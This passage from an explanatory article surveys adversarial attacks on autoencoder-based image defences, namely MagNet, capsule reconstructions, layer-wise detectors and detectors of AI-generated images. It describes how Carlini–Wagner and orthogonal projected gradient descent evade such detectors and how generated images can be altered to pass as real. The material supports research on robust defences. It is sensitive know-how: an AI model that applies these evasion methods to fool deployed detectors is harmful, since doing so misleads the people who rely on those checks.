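If the attacker's target class scores 5 after one autoencoder repairs the image and the best rival scores 6, that autoencoder adds 1 to the classifier loss. Once the target class leads by 1, a larger lead doesn't reduce the loss further. The attack aims for this margin so that the image still works on an autoencoder the attacker has never seen. For the same reason, Carlini and Wagner set their own thresholds to reject 1 percent of clean images, which is stricter than MagNet's 0.1 percent. The attacker only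 needs to get the reconstruction error below the threshold.

They ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent on each image to make the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. They then tested the altered images on a separately trained MagNet. The distortion is the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images over the first 1,000 test images.

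| Dataset | Defence | Success rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

With MagNet in place, the attacker therefore had to make changes 37 percent larger on digits and 50 percent larger on photographs, far less than the tenfold increase in the thermometer example. Carlini and Wagner give a rounded figure of about 30 percent for all three defences they attacked. A distortion of 0.45 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of about 2 grey levels out of 255 per value. A distortion of 2.25 on a digit is about 20 levels per pixel.

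Choosing the autoencoder at random failed as a defense because networks trained on the same images for the same task resemble one another, so an image that fools 32 of them by a margin will probably fool another.

Repairing an image can also amplify the attacker's change. Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence that repairs images with a different kind of generative network. The altered images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the repaired versions were 5.8 away.

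Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in MagNet without knowing about the defence. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) finds that MagNet is vulnerable to attacks that keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small. The design of the autoencoders may contribute to other weaknesses. The CIFAR-10 networks and one of the two MNIST detectors never shrink the image, so they have no bottleneck to stop them from copying an adversarial one. Meng and Chen added noise during training only for the CIFAR-10 networks.

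### Tying the reconstruction to the predicted class

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence first attack it with full knowledge of its weights. If the defence depends on secret weights, the tester should train a copy and attack that, instead of attacking the unprotected classifier and hoping the images transfer. An attack on a reconstruction check should search for images that fool the classifier and keep the reconstruction error below the threshold.

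Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, and Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested their own design in this way. They used capsule networks, in which a separate group of units describes each class. The decoder receives only the units of the predicted class. If the network classifies an altered 4 as a 9, the decoder has to draw a 9, which should differ from the input unless the input really looks like a 9. MagNet's autoencoder does not use the predicted class, so it can accurately reconstruct a 4 that the classifier labels as a 9.

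Qin and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 percent of clean images raised an alarm. On MNIST, projected gradient descent changed the capsule network's prediction 99 percent of the time, and the check detected all of these images. The Carlini–Wagner attack always changed the prediction, and 19 percent of its images went undetected. With an ordinary convolutional network whose decoder ignored the predicted class, 63 percent went undetected.

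They then designed an attack that also minimizes the reconstruction error. It produced images that passed the check, but it changed the classifier's answer much less often. Many of the successful images resembled the wrong class, so a person might mislabel them too. This fits the thermometer example, where a good defence lets the attacker succeed only by really changing the input. Frosst and colleagues saw the same result with their earlier attack.

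The evidence is strongest for simple images. Qin and colleagues found the most undetected attacks on photographs of house numbers, and note that pixel-wise distance is a poor measure of visual similarity for larger colour images.

### Later detectors tested only against unaware attackers

The published tests of three later detectors leave out an attacker who also lowers the error.

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, train autoencoders on the classifier's hidden layers, reasoning that a tiny change to the pixels grows as it passes through the network. They feed each layer's reconstruction error and code length to an outlier detector trained on clean images. In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) attach a decoder to the classifier's own feature layers, so that disturbing those features also spoils the reconstruction.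 *Nowhere to Hide*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), uses a small autoencoder to detect attacks from the reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's output after reconstruction.

| Detector | Attacker in the tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise autoencoders | Targets only the classifier | AUC from 0.62 to 0.99, depending on the attack, dataset and classifier |
| DAFAR | Unaware of the defence | Caught all single-step (FGSM) attacks on MNIST and most on CIFAR-10, with 0.16% and 3.49% false alarms |
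| *Nowhere to Hide* | Unaware of the defence | Caught 94% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection |

The layer-wise results were weakest against attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. With one classifier on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.98 for an iterated gradient attack but 0.65 for DeepFool. Training the final detector on examples of each attack raised the AUC for DeepFool to 0.91, but a defender would not have examples of a new attack. Wójcik and colleagues warn that results for particular attacks may not support general claims.

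Liu, Yi and colleagues define an attacker who knows the defence but report no result for one. They argue that attackers rarely get full information about commercial software, and they mainly consider "gray-box" attackers, which in their paper means attackers who don't know the defence exists. This is a much weaker test than Meng and Chen's, whose gray-box attacker knows everything except the weights. Sharing the classifier's features may make an aware attacker's job harder, as in the capsule networks, but these experiments don't test that.

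Liu, Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker is "unaware that our detector has been deployed". Their two numbers closely resemble the quantities that MagNet's detectors measure, and Carlini and Wagner evaded MagNet's detectors on CIFAR-10. Even if the attacker is unaware, the detector from Liu, Zhao and colleagues flags 10 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Their comparison also includes MagNet, which detected less than 4 percent of the images in eight of nine attack settings on CIFAR-10. This may be consistent with Meng and Chen's figures, because a detection rate does not count images that the reformer repairs. It suggests that much of MagNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from the reformer rather than the detectors.

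### Stronger attacks, and a check that works in reverse

Attacking a classifier and a detector at once became easier after 2021. If the attacker simply adds the two losses, a step that helps with one can undo progress on the other. Orthogonal projected gradient descent, from Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, works on one loss at a time and removes the part of each step that would affect the other. If a is the gradient of the classifier loss and b that of the detector's score, the attacker follows

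a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) × b

With a = (3, 1) and b = (0, 1), this gives (3, 0). A small step in that direction changes the classifier's answer and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. The method reduced four published detection defences to 0 percent accuracy without being detected. It needs only gradients, which can also be computed for an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) responds by training the detector on attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) reports that a single-layer autoencoder partly restored an object detector's performance under one kind of noise attack, but notes that it did not test attackers who know about the autoencoder, the same omission that Carlini and Wagner criticized.

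The most recent work concerns AI-generated images, which several detectors identify by a low reconstruction error rather than a high one. Many image generators produce a compressed code and use an autoencoder's decoder to turn it into a picture. The same autoencoder rebuilds that picture more accurately than it rebuilds a real photograph. Someone who wants to pass off a generated image as real to these detectors therefore has to raise the error.

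Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested two ways of doing so. One pushes the image's code away from its original position, and the other directly increases the perceived difference between the image and its reconstruction. They altered 300 images from three generators by between 1 and 10 grey levels per pixel and compared them with 100 real photographs. The AUC of all three detectors fell substantially as the permitted change grew. Compressing or blurring the altered images did not remove the effect.

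This attacker has an easier task than MagNet's attacker, because reconstruction error cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. For the same reason, false alarms were the easier attack on digit detectors. Keeping the autoencoder's weights secret also does little to help the defender, because the check works best with the generator's own autoencoder, and anyone who made the image with an openly available model already has a copy. Demchenko and colleagues found that the altered images could still pass as real even when the detector used a different autoencoder.
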